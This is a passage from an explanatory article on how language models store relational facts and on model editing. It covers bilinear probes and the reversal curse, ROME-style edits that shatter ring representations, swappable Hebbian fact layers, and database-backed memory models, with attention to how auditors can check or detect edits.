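In the model that had inferred the withheld facts, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose sharply in layers 6 to 9 and peaked above 95 percent. The linear and translation probes stayed near or below one third, the accuracy expected from a probe that used only the family and the relation, not the subject. In the other model, all three probes did poorly at every layer.

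The results for individual relations are more mixed. In the models without the curse, translation worked for husband and wife, where each person has exactly one partner. A few models with the curse had accurate linear maps for some relations, while the models without it had none. An auditor who looked only for linear maps could therefore have identified the wrong models as structured.

The comparison between the probes was not quite even. A bilinear matrix has about 800,000 adjustable numbers and a translation has only 896, while the researchers calculated the linear maps from the model's derivatives instead of fitting them. But the bilinear probe failed on the model with the curse, so its flexibility can't explain its success on the model without it.

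A good bilinear fit also doesn't prove that a model works this way. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a bilinear probe with 81.1 percent accuracy in a model that, according to the paper's main analysis, relates entities by adding a vector.

Kim and colleagues then checked whether the fitted matrices follow the algebra of the example. In the middle layers of the model without the curse, the transposed husband matrix identified wives, and matrix products, such as that of the mother and husband matrices, identified relatives such as fathers. Both tests failed in the model with the curse.

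The transpose test adds less than it seems to, because the fitting method guarantees its result. For any table $X$ and matrix $M$,

$$\lVert X^T - A\,M A^T \rVert = \lVert X - A\,M^T A^T \rVert$$

so the best matrix for a transposed table is the transpose of the best matrix for the original. In the families used for fitting, the table of wives is exactly the transposed table of husbands. With the same $\lambda$, the method therefore gives $M_{\text{wife}} = M_{\text{husband}}^T$ whatever the model has learned, and the transposed matrix succeeds wherever the ordinary probe for wives does. The product test is better evidence. Nothing in the method makes the product of two fitted matrices match a third, so its success depends on how the model has arranged the people's vectors.

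The researchers' evidence that the structure matters comes from editing the model. They did not change the vectors to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly. They suspect that particular attention heads carry out the bilinear comparison, since attention also multiplies pairs of vectors, but they leave this for future work.

### Giving Emily a new husband

In each model, Kim and colleagues edited 50 facts about husbands, one at a time. Each edit replaced the husband with another member of the same family. In Emily's family, such an edit might replace Curtis with Julian. Five other facts should then change:

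- Julian's wife is Emily.
- Jacob's father is Julian, and so is his sister Brenda's.
- Julian's son is Jacob, and his daughter is Brenda.

For each edit, the researchers trained the model on the single new sentence, updating only the output matrix of one MLP layer. They repeated every edit at each of the 12 layers, always starting from the unedited model.

The edited fact changed almost every time, whether or not the model had the curse. The facts it entailed mostly changed too in models without the curse, but almost never in models with it. All the edits were in families whose father facts had been in the training text, so the models had seen many sentences naming the old father. In the structured models, one new sentence about a husband was enough to override those sentences.

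Locality was also better in the structured models, both within the edited family and in other families. This is some evidence against the worry that shared structure makes edits spill over into unrelated facts. However, the locality score within the family left out all facts about the new husband, because he might already have a wife and children, and it isn't clear what should happen to them.

Across the models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe predicted how well entailed facts updated after an edit, with an $R^2$ of 0.939. An auditor could have used the probe to measure the structure before any edit and forecast which models would stay consistent. This directly supports the claim that structured knowledge behaves predictably, and the forecast covers changes to the model as well as new questions.

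The correlation of 0.939 probably overstates how well probing predicts the edits. Many of the models either failed on the withheld facts or got nearly all of them right, and any measure that separates those two groups will correlate strongly with any other that does. Asking the models for the withheld fathers and mothers might have predicted the edits about as well, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also used the best layer for probing and the best layer for editing in each model, but an auditor would not know the best editing layer until after making the edits.

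Edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to occur where the structure is still forming, so that later layers work with the corrected version. This is plausible, but it means the layers where an auditor finds the structure are not the best ones to edit.

The entailments hold only in this simplified world, where a mother's husband is always the father of her children. If a real Emily remarried, Jacob's father would stay the same. If the records had her husband's name wrong, they would usually need correcting for Jacob's father too. The new sentence about her husband would be identical in both cases, so a model that always changed Jacob's father to match would sometimes be wrong.

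### Right in both directions, but stored twice

Kim and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse comes from how models represent knowledge. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) propose a related explanation, that models' representations of concepts are entangled. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that a model can also avoid the curse without any shared structure.

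In one study, researchers tested training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. On a simple artificial dataset, these methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about 100 percent. When they never hid the first entity, so the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero.

The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A linear probe that looked for a consistent difference between their vectors also had trouble distinguishing a fact and its reverse from a fact paired with some other fact. The researchers think the models store the two directions as separate entries. If so, an auditor can't infer a shared structure from correct answers in both directions, and an edit to one entry might leave the other unchanged, although the researchers did not test edits. However, the probe could miss a bilinear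 or other nonlinear link between the two directions.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, attribute these failures to word order rather than missing structure. They also trained small models from scratch on invented families. With suitable training, models that had read "A is the father of B" correctly answered more than 95 percent of questions like "Who is the son of A?", which require the inverse relation but keep the names in the same order. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question gave B and asked for A. On this account, a model may have learned that "father" and "son" are inverses and still be unable to retrieve the first name when given the second. Kim and colleagues' withheld facts required this harder direction, so their structured models must have overcome the order problem.

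A small change to the training text can also help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information. In a pretrained one-billion-parameter model, the success rate on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50 percent.

Their explanation resembles the one for how a model comes to infer that Raul speaks French. Suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob:

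| | has the name Bob | has Alice as his wife |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's husband | yes (the fact itself) | yes (from the added sentence about Alice) |
| Bob | yes (from the added sentence about Bob) | ? |

Training that favors a small nuclear norm fills the gap with "yes", as it did for Raul. Ma and colleagues proved that this happens in a one-layer transformer under idealized conditions. Weight decay may have had a similar effect on the family models, because keeping two matrices small also limits the nuclear norm of their product.

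### Looking for the same link in pretrained models

Kim and colleagues trained their models only on tidy sentences about identical families. They say it is an open question whether large pretrained models contain similar structures, and they doubt that these models store all knowledge in one form.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) looked for relations of this kind in pretrained models by applying bilinear probes to six relations between words, including synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes. The models represented asymmetric relations, such as part to whole, only moderately well, and symmetric ones, such as synonymy, less well. Researchers have also found linear maps for relations in pretrained models, but *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) argues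 that these maps pick out broad properties instead of distinct relations.

Editing a fact in a pretrained model still often fails to update the facts that follow from it. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of up to 24 percent between performance on edited facts and on the facts that follow from them.

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how an edit to one fact would affect related facts. For each fact, they calculated the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the probability of the answer fastest. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edits carried over better between related facts whose gradients were more similar, with correlations as high as 0.85.

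Similar gradients can also spread errors. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Some even answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) explains why this happens. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights changes the score of a fact with gradient $\phi$ by about $\phi^T \Delta\theta$. The gradients of a fact and its negation must therefore point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, if every small edit that raises one score is to lower the other by the same amount. In Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, the measured cosine was about 0.85, so an edit that makes a statement more likely tends to make its negation more likely too.

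They also proved a limit for facts that depend on two others, as "Jacob's father is Curtis" depends on who his mother is and whom she married. Suppose a fixed rule combines the gradients of two statements into the gradient of "both are true", and suppose the rule is linear in each of them. The proof has three steps:

1. "$p$ and $p$" means the same as $p$, so combining $\phi$ with itself must give $\phi$.
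2. The negation of $p$ has the gradient $-\phi$, and for the same reason, combining $-\phi$ with itself must give $-\phi$.
3. But in a rule that is linear in each input, the two minus signs cancel, and the result is $\phi$. So $\phi = -\phi$, which is possible only if $\phi$ is zero.

No arrangement of gradients can therefore guarantee that every small edit carries over correctly to both negations and combined facts. This is consistent with the family experiment, where edits did carry over to the children's father. Chang and colleagues' result rules out a guarantee for all small edits, whereas Kim and colleagues made particular edits, often in several steps, and the later layers could respond to them nonlinearly. An edit can also damage the structure it relies on, so a structure that an auditor reads before the edit may no longer be intact afterward.

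In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) used a measure that needs less computation, the cosine between the model's activations for two facts at a single layer. They tested it with five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Its rank correlation with how much editing one fact changed the model's output on the other was about 0.70 to 0.92, although a second analysis in the same paper gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. The researchers also chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise such correlations.

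Their measure predicts how much an answer will change after an edit, but not whether the change will be correct. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was closely entangled with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427, though few of those 1,257 can depend on her citizenship. Neither Baser and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues tested for a bilinear structure, and Cao and colleagues didn't edit their models, so these studies don't test how bilinear structure relates to the effects of edits in pretrained models. An auditor could still use the similarity scores to choose which facts to recheck after an edit.

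## Rings and calendar months, where an edit damages the structure

In the family experiment, one new sentence about Emily's husband was enough to update the facts that depended on it. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, which studied another model with a clear internal structure. Changing a single fact could make that model wrong about most of the others, including unrelated ones.

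### Three circles of numbers

The entities in this experiment are the numbers from 1 to 2,048, which the researchers arranged around a circle in random order. They did this three times, so each entity has a place on three unrelated circles. Each circle has eight relations, which lead to the entity one, two, three or four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. That makes 24 relations and 49,152 facts. Facts on the same circle constrain each other, because moving two places clockwise twice must lead to the same entity as moving four places clockwise.

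The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. They left out one fact from many inverse pairs, such as "567 comes after 1154" and "1154 comes before 567". The trained model recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the circle, and did just as well on the withheld inverses. It also got 79 to 94 percent of untrained two-step combinations right.

In the second attention layer, the vectors for the 2,048 entities under a given relation form a ring, in the same order as the circle. This is geometric storage, like the maps of the path-star graphs, but it is crowded because the model's embeddings have only 24 dimensions for three circles of 2,048 entities.

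### How ROME rewrites one fact

The researchers changed facts in this model mainly with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name in prompts to GPT-2 XL, then restored parts of the model's original activity to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name had a large effect. ROME therefore treats the second matrix of one such layer, $W$, as a key-value memory.

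To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key $k$ for the Space Needle. This is the average vector that enters $W$ at the end of the name, over a set of short random texts that end with it.
2. It searches for a value $v$, an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. It changes $W$ so that $k$ now produces $v$.

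The third step has an exact formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + (v - Wk)\,u^T, \qquad u = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

Here $v - Wk$ is the correction to the layer's output, and $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly existing keys use each direction. The added matrix has rank one, so every key $k'$ receives the same correction, scaled by $u^T k'$. This factor is exactly 1 for the edited key and would ideally be 0 for all the others.

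In two dimensions, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose we want the key $k = (1, 1)$ to produce $v = (1, 3)$, so the correction is $(0, 2)$. Suppose also that existing keys mostly lie along the first axis, with $C$ equal to 9 in that direction and 1 in the other. Then $u = (0.1,\ 0.9)$, and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0.2&2.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

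The edited key now gives (1, 3), as intended. A key in the common direction, (1, 0), gives (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 0), which is a small error. But a key in the rare direction, (0, 1), gives (0, 2.8) instead of (0, 1). ROME keeps errors small for keys that resemble most of the others, but allows larger errors for unusual keys that overlap with the edited one. Doubling the correction would double both errors.

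ROME's successor MEMIT writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes from the change every direction that a large sample of existing keys uses noticeably. In the example, it would replace $u$ with (0, 1). The common key would then keep its output exactly, but the rare key would receive the whole correction.

### One edit, thousands of wrong answers

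Nishi and colleagues made corrective edits, which replaced wrong answers the model had learned, and counterfactual edits, which replaced a right answer with a wrong one that was one to four places away on the circle. For each edit, one circle contained the edited fact, a second supplied facts the editing method was supposed to preserve, and the third was not used.

With ROME, a correction lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average. A counterfactual edit cost about 2 points at distance 1, about 67 at distance 2, and between 75 and 78 at distances 3 and 4. The losses were nearly the same on all three circles. The table gives the average loss on the circle that played no part, for ROME and three later methods. (PMET is another method in the same family.)

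| Method | Correction | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

These losses are far too large to follow from the new fact. A model could accommodate the fact by moving one entity a few places along its circle, which would change less than 1 percent of the facts on that circle and none on the other two.

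Oddly, correcting an error with ROME did more harm on average than inserting a falsehood at distance 1. But the average for corrections combines cases where the model kept both the ring and its accuracy with cases where it lost both.

ROME's formula suggests why the damage spreads. All 49,152 facts pass through the matrix that ROME changes, and any key that overlaps with the edited one receives part of the correction. A more distant target probably needs a larger correction, which would disturb the other keys more. But this doesn't explain why the damage jumps sharply between distances 1 and 2.

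### Measuring the distortion

Nishi and colleagues call the loss of the ring "representation shattering". To measure it, they record the distances between all pairs of entities in the model's activity, before the edit ($D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$), and calculate

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If no distance changes, $R$ is 0.

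$R$ measures how much the distances have changed, so it can be above zero even when the structure is intact. If four entities sit at the corners of a square and two neighbors swap places, the square is as perfect as before, but $R$ is 0.29. If the square doubles in size, $R$ is 1. The researchers deliberately made $R$ sensitive to swaps, because when one entity takes another's place, what the model stores has changed.

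Across the corrective edits, $R$ predicted the loss of accuracy with an $r^2$ of 0.905. For counterfactual edits with ROME, the average $R$ on the edited circle was 1.8 at distance 1, 21.9 at distance 2, 26.2 at distance 3 and 27.9 at distance 4 (apparently percentages). The researchers consider this compelling evidence, though not formal proof, that the distortion causes the errors. But an edit that disturbs the weights more would probably raise $R$ and lower accuracy even if the shape of the ring played no special role.

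$R$ is also less informative for the later methods. With MEMIT, $R$ on the uninvolved circle fell from 8.4 to 7.7 between distances 3 and 4, even though the loss of recall grew from 64 to 70 points. So $R$ clearly separates harmless edits from destructive ones, but it doesn't reliably rank the destructive ones.

Wrong answers could also make a ring look broken in the paper's pictures, because the researchers used the edited model's own answers in deciding how to draw the ring. They did this to make the pictures easier to read. Distortion is still visible in the versions without this step, and the step doesn't affect $R$.

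### Moving the months in Llama 3

Nishi and colleagues tested whether rings in pretrained language models break in the same way by using MEMIT on the circle of months in the chat version of Llama 3 8B. They edited statements like "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", replacing September with August, July or June. Each test consisted of 36 such edits, one for each combination of 12 months and 3 intervals, all wrong by the same number of months.

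As the error grew from one month to three, the ring of months became more distorted, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of academic questions, gradually declined. The ring broke in a similar way in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer.

This shows that the distortion isn't limited to a tiny model trained on numbers. It is weaker evidence that the broken ring caused the lower score, because few academic questions depend on the order of the months. It seems more likely that the same edits damaged both the ring and other things the model needs.

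In a smaller test with 25 European cities, the researchers edited which country the model places each city in. Moving a city to the country farthest away in the model's activity caused only about 15 percent more distortion, on average, than moving it to the closest one. The researchers found no clear tree of cities and countries in the activity, so distance may matter less there than on a ring.

### Why did the families survive?

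One possible explanation is that the family edits fitted the structure. A family with a different husband is still consistent once the other relations change to match. On the circles, a counterfactual edit changes the answer for one relation, and the other seven then contradict it.

The editing method could also be responsible for the damage. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the new sentence, whereas ROME calculates a change and forces it in. They cite the ring experiments as a sign that aggressive editing can destroy a structure that gentler editing would have used. But they also changed only one matrix in one MLP layer, so the damage can't come from restricting an edit to a small part of the model.

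Researchers have tested the first explanation only in part. With the same method, more distant edits did more harm, which supports it. But corrections also did harm, even though they bring the model closer to the true circle. In a test of the second explanation, replacing ROME with related methods reduced the damage, but the pattern remained. Neither team made the direct comparison by fine-tuning the ring model or using ROME on the families.

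Crowding may also explain the damage. The family models had 896 dimensions for 10,000 people, while the ring model had 24 for 2,048 entities on three circles. Nishi and colleagues suspect that edits are fragile because models compress unrelated facts into overlapping parts of the same space. If so, the same edits might do less harm in a wider model.

### Detecting an edit

Because shared structure can spread damage, changing one fact in such a model may ruin answers about unrelated circles. An auditor therefore has to check more than the edited fact and the facts it entails.

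Widespread damage is easy to notice. After a typical ROME edit at distance 2, the model answers only about 30 percent of questions correctly, so ten random questions would almost certainly reveal a problem. If the model were a lookup table with one false entry among 49,152, a thousand random questions would have only a 2 percent chance of including it. Structure therefore makes crude tampering easier to detect. It helps less with a subtle falsehood, because an edit at distance 1 lowers recall by only about 2 points and barely changes $R$.

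$R$ has limited use for detection because it requires a copy of the model from before the edit, and an auditor who has that copy can compare the weights instead. Without it, the auditor could look for an expected shape, such as the ring of months, but a missing ring might only mean that the model never learned one.

The edited model's weights may reveal more. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector, $u^T$, to every row of the matrix it changes. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the edited layer from this rank-one pattern, and the relation involved from the edited matrix. Other ways of changing a model may not leave the same trace.

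### Can an editor protect the structure?

AlphaEdit was an early attempt to protect existing knowledge by restricting the direction of an edit. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the locality score fell from 89 to 68 with AlphaEdit and to 52 with MEMIT. On the circles, where the structure is known exactly, AlphaEdit also did less harm than ROME but still caused a drop of nearly 48 points at distance 2.

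Newer methods try to protect the geometry more explicitly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, treat an edit as moving a small region of a curved surface while the rest stays in place. Their method penalizes changes in proportion to how much existing keys use each direction, much as ROME does, and steers each edit away from the keys of earlier ones. It also chooses where to write. The least disturbance that a correction $r$ can cause at a key $k$ is

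$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the denominator is 1/9 for the common key (1, 0) and 1 for the rare key (0, 1), so the same correction causes nine times as much disturbance when made at the common key. A long passage has many possible keys, and ManiEdit picks the unusual ones.

After 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the model's accuracy at judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrases stayed within about one percentage point of the original. With two older methods, accuracy had fallen to nearly zero after 100 edits. However, a model could do well on these three tasks even if many of its stored facts were wrong.

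*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that blocks all changes in the directions that existing keys use most. The method remained stable through 10,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, while AlphaEdit collapsed completely. On GPT-J, though, the share of unrelated questions that the model answered correctly fell from 14.3 to 6.1 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for AlphaEdit. In these experiments, a larger total disturbance did not always mean worse locality, so the directions an edit disturbs may matter more than the total amount of disturbance.

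Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They point out that a model's activity is very weak in some directions, so even a small edit can be large by comparison. If activity in one direction typically has a size of 0.01, a change of 0.05 is five times the normal signal. Across increasing numbers of edits, greater relative distortion was correlated with worse locality for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.73). For AlphaEdit the correlation was 0.03, so an auditor could not have used this measure to predict its side effects.

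In the same experiments, a method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt did better than every method that changed the weights. On a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, it gave the updated answer 90 percent of the time after a series of edits, compared with 46 percent for AlphaEdit, and its locality score did not change. The method slows the model's answers. An auditor can read the stored text, but the old facts remain in the weights.

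## Books and authors, a lookup table built to be replaced

The methods that damaged the rings all adjusted a layer that was already storing other facts. An editor could instead replace the layer with one built from a corrected list. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a small transformer that maps 16,384 books to their authors. These authors are as unpredictable as the towns' mayors, so the layer is a lookup table. Anyone with the list can check every fact in the layer directly, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that memorized facts cannot be verified.

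### Building a layer from a list

Give each book title a vector $k$, its key, and each author a vector $v$, its value. The simplest way to store the list is the associative matrix from the example of the hundred towns, with one product for each book:

$$W = \sum_{i} v_i\, k_i^T$$

This is called a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. To look up a book, we multiply $W$ by its key and choose the author whose vector has the highest dot product with the result.

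Suppose the list has three books: *1984* by George Orwell, *It* by Stephen King and *And Then There Were None* by Agatha Christie. All the vectors have length one, and the authors' vectors are perpendicular. The keys are only nearly perpendicular, and the key for *1984* has a dot product of 0.2 with the key for *It* and −0.1 with the key for the Christie novel. Then

$$W k_{1984} = 1\, v_{\text{Orwell}} + 0.2\, v_{\text{King}} - 0.1\, v_{\text{Christie}}$$

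Orwell scores 1, King 0.2 and Christie −0.1, so the memory gives the right answer by a margin of 0.8. The 1 is the signal, and the other two scores are cross-talk from the other facts. Enough cross-talk can make the answer wrong. If the list contained twelve novels by King, and each one's key had a dot product of 0.1 with the key for *1984*, King would score 1.2 and the memory would return King instead of Orwell.

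Garcia and colleagues' MLP layer reduces cross-talk by squaring the dot products. The 0.2 becomes 0.04, which raises the margin to 0.96, and the twelve King novels together contribute only 0.12. To get the squares, the layer multiplies its input by two random matrices, $A$ and $G$, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

$$\phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^T, \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x)$$

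Apart from a scaling factor, $\phi(k)^T\phi(x)$ equals $(k^T x)^2$ on average, and the approximation improves as the layer gets wider. All the facts are in $B$, while $A$ and $G$ contain nothing about books.

If $K$ is the layer's approximation of the squared dot product, the margin of the right author $i$ over another author $j$ is

$$\gamma_{ij} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j)^T v_i\, K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \ne i} (v_i - v_j)^T v_t\, K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

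The layer has stored a fact if this is positive for every other author.

For keys and values that point in random directions, the researchers proved that the smallest margin in the whole layer is very likely to be at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the number of neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. The number of weights is proportional to $md$, so the margin stays positive as long as the number of weights grows in proportion to $F \log F$. No other design could do fundamentally better. Picking one of 16,384 authors takes 14 bits, so the whole list takes about 229,000 bits (29 kilobytes), and each weight can hold only so many. Doubling the list multiplies the number of weights needed by about 2.14.

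Real embeddings are more crowded than random ones, which raises the number of weights needed by a factor that depends on how crowded they are. The researchers' best version fits $A$ and $G$ to the list instead of choosing them at random, so the same number of weights can store more facts.

### Room for noise

Inside a transformer, attention has to pick out the book title from the rest of the sentence, and it passes on the key with some noise. Suppose the noise moves the key by at most $\varepsilon$, and the layer's output moves at most $L$ times as far as its input. The answer is then certain to stay right if, for every other author $j$,

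$$\gamma_{ij} > L\,\varepsilon\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert$$

Garcia and colleagues tested this with 2,048 facts and layers of increasing width. On its own, a layer answered every question correctly as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer around it kept making mistakes until the margin was clearly larger. The noise also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt, so a margin large enough for short prompts may be too small for long ones.

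An auditor who tests only the layer can't be sure that the whole model will give the right answers. In the experiment with books, a layer trained only to rank the right author first was right about every book when tested alone, but the transformer that used it was right only about 90 percent of the time. A layer trained to reproduce the author's whole vector was right 99.98 percent of the time alone, and the transformer that used it was right 99.84 percent of the time.

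### Changing 1,638 authors at once

The books came from the website Goodreads, with one book per author. The researchers wrote each fact in 16 ways, such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". They put a finished fact layer into a one-layer transformer, froze that layer and trained the rest of the model around it. A small second component learned the wording of the sentences.

They then assigned new authors to as many as 10 percent of the books. For each set of changes, they made a new layer from the complete corrected list and swapped it in without further training. For comparison, they used ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to make the same changes in the old layer. The table shows the results for 1,638 edits. The score is the harmonic mean of the three columns before it, so it is low if any of them is low.

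| Method | Edited facts | Edited facts, reworded | Unedited facts | Score | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the layer | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.41 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the ratio divides perplexity after an edit by perplexity before it. Swapping the layer raised perplexity by a factor of only 1.02. But the researchers measured this on the other words in the same sentences about books, so the result doesn't show how a swap would affect a model's general writing.

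AlphaEdit scored 0.924 when only 2 percent of the facts changed, so its weakness is mainly in making many edits. It also had a harder task, because it had to change 1,638 facts while leaving 14,746 others alone, whereas the swap started from a complete list of right answers. The swap is therefore more like restoring a corrected database than editing a model.

The fact layers in the table were trained by gradient descent on the list, not built from the formula. Swapping still scored above 0.98 with layers built from the best version of the formula, which needed twice as many neurons. The best of the other methods scored 0.847. An earlier paper from the same group, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar result, with the loss on other tokens rising by about 3 percent.

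Swapping in a new layer doesn't update related entries after an edit. If the list also recorded which book each author wrote, the editor would have to correct those entries too, or the new layer would contain the same inconsistencies as the list.

### Why an auditor can check this table

An auditor who has the list can compute the margin of every fact. With 16,384 titles and as many authors, this takes about 268 million scores, which a single graphics chip can calculate in well under a second. The margins show which facts the layer has stored and how much noise each can tolerate. Somebody still has to compare the list with a library catalog to find out whether it is true.

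The check is complete only if all the facts are in that layer, but attention also has weights that can memorize facts. To find out whether it had, Garcia and colleagues replaced the fact layer with one that stored a different list, then tested whether the transformer answered from the new list. To get transformers that passed, they had to remove a connection that carries information around the attention step and freeze some of the attention weights. When they required only right answers on the original list, transformers stored two to eight times as many facts with a fact layer of the same size, probably because attention had learned some of them. An auditor who examined only the fact layer of such a model would miss the facts stored in attention.

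A lookup table that arises in ordinary training has none of these advantages. Nobody has a list of the facts that Pythia 2.8B learned about athletes, so an auditor doesn't know which margins to compute. The lookup is also spread over five layers that do other work as well.

Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP layer of the usual form can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory, a sum with one term for each stored example, after a correction for how the layer's neurons vary together. But the proof works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, including ones the layer never saw in training, so the sum contains whichever examples the auditor chose and can't reveal which facts the layer learned.

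### Language models that look facts up in a database

The book experiment worked because the researchers kept the facts separate from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, applied the same principle to language models, in a design now known as a limited-memory language model. They used another model to extract 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, stored them in a database, and inserted a database query before each fact in the training text. They trained the model to write the query but not to predict the answer, so training did little to make it memorize the answer. When the finished model writes a query such as "Napoleon, birthplace", a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the answer into the text.

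This is the easiest kind of memory to inspect, because each entry is a readable fact and each query leaves a record. An editor can delete a fact by removing its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 200 invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5 percent of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned that data, and its other abilities did not suffer. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which describes a successor to this design, reports similar results.

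Some knowledge still stays in the weights. The table shows how a model with 382 million parameters performed with and without its database, compared with an ordinary model trained on the same text.

| | Supported statements in biographies | Completed facts |
|---|---|---|
| With the database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Without the database | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |

Without its database, the model still completed 38.5 percent of the facts. It may have guessed some of them, because an answer counts as right if it is among the first five words the model predicts, and some sentences contain hints. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove all factual knowledge from the weights.

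Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured what survives the deletion of individual facts. They tested the same 382-million-parameter model on deleted facts 12,228 times, using 13 databases and six styles of question. With the database switched off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time, or about 13 times. This is far below 38.5 percent, but the test was stricter. It required the exact answer, and the model's query had just returned "unknown", which may have discouraged it from answering.

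More answers came back with the database on, at a rate of 0.7 percent for the original database and 13.6 percent for databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with paraphrases. For example, after they deleted the capital of the United States, the search found an entry giving Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government", and the model answered correctly. In another database, the closest remaining entry gave the country's largest city, so the model named New York as the capital. The search was set to return the nearest entry even when nothing matched well, so deleting a fact could produce a false answer instead of "I don't know".

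These rates may understate how much a deletion leaves behind. Even before any deletion, the model gave the exact answer only 33 to 46 percent of the time, so it would have got many of the deleted facts wrong anyway. But according to the audit, most of the remaining risk is in the database rather than the weights, and a person can search the database for paraphrases.

### Memories made of weights

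Other designs keep facts apart from the main model but store them as learned numbers, which nobody can read directly. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Apple's Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion web documents into nested clusters by topic and gave each cluster its own block of weights. The model loads only the blocks that match the question. A block changes only when the model trains on documents from its cluster, so an auditor can tell which documents shaped it.

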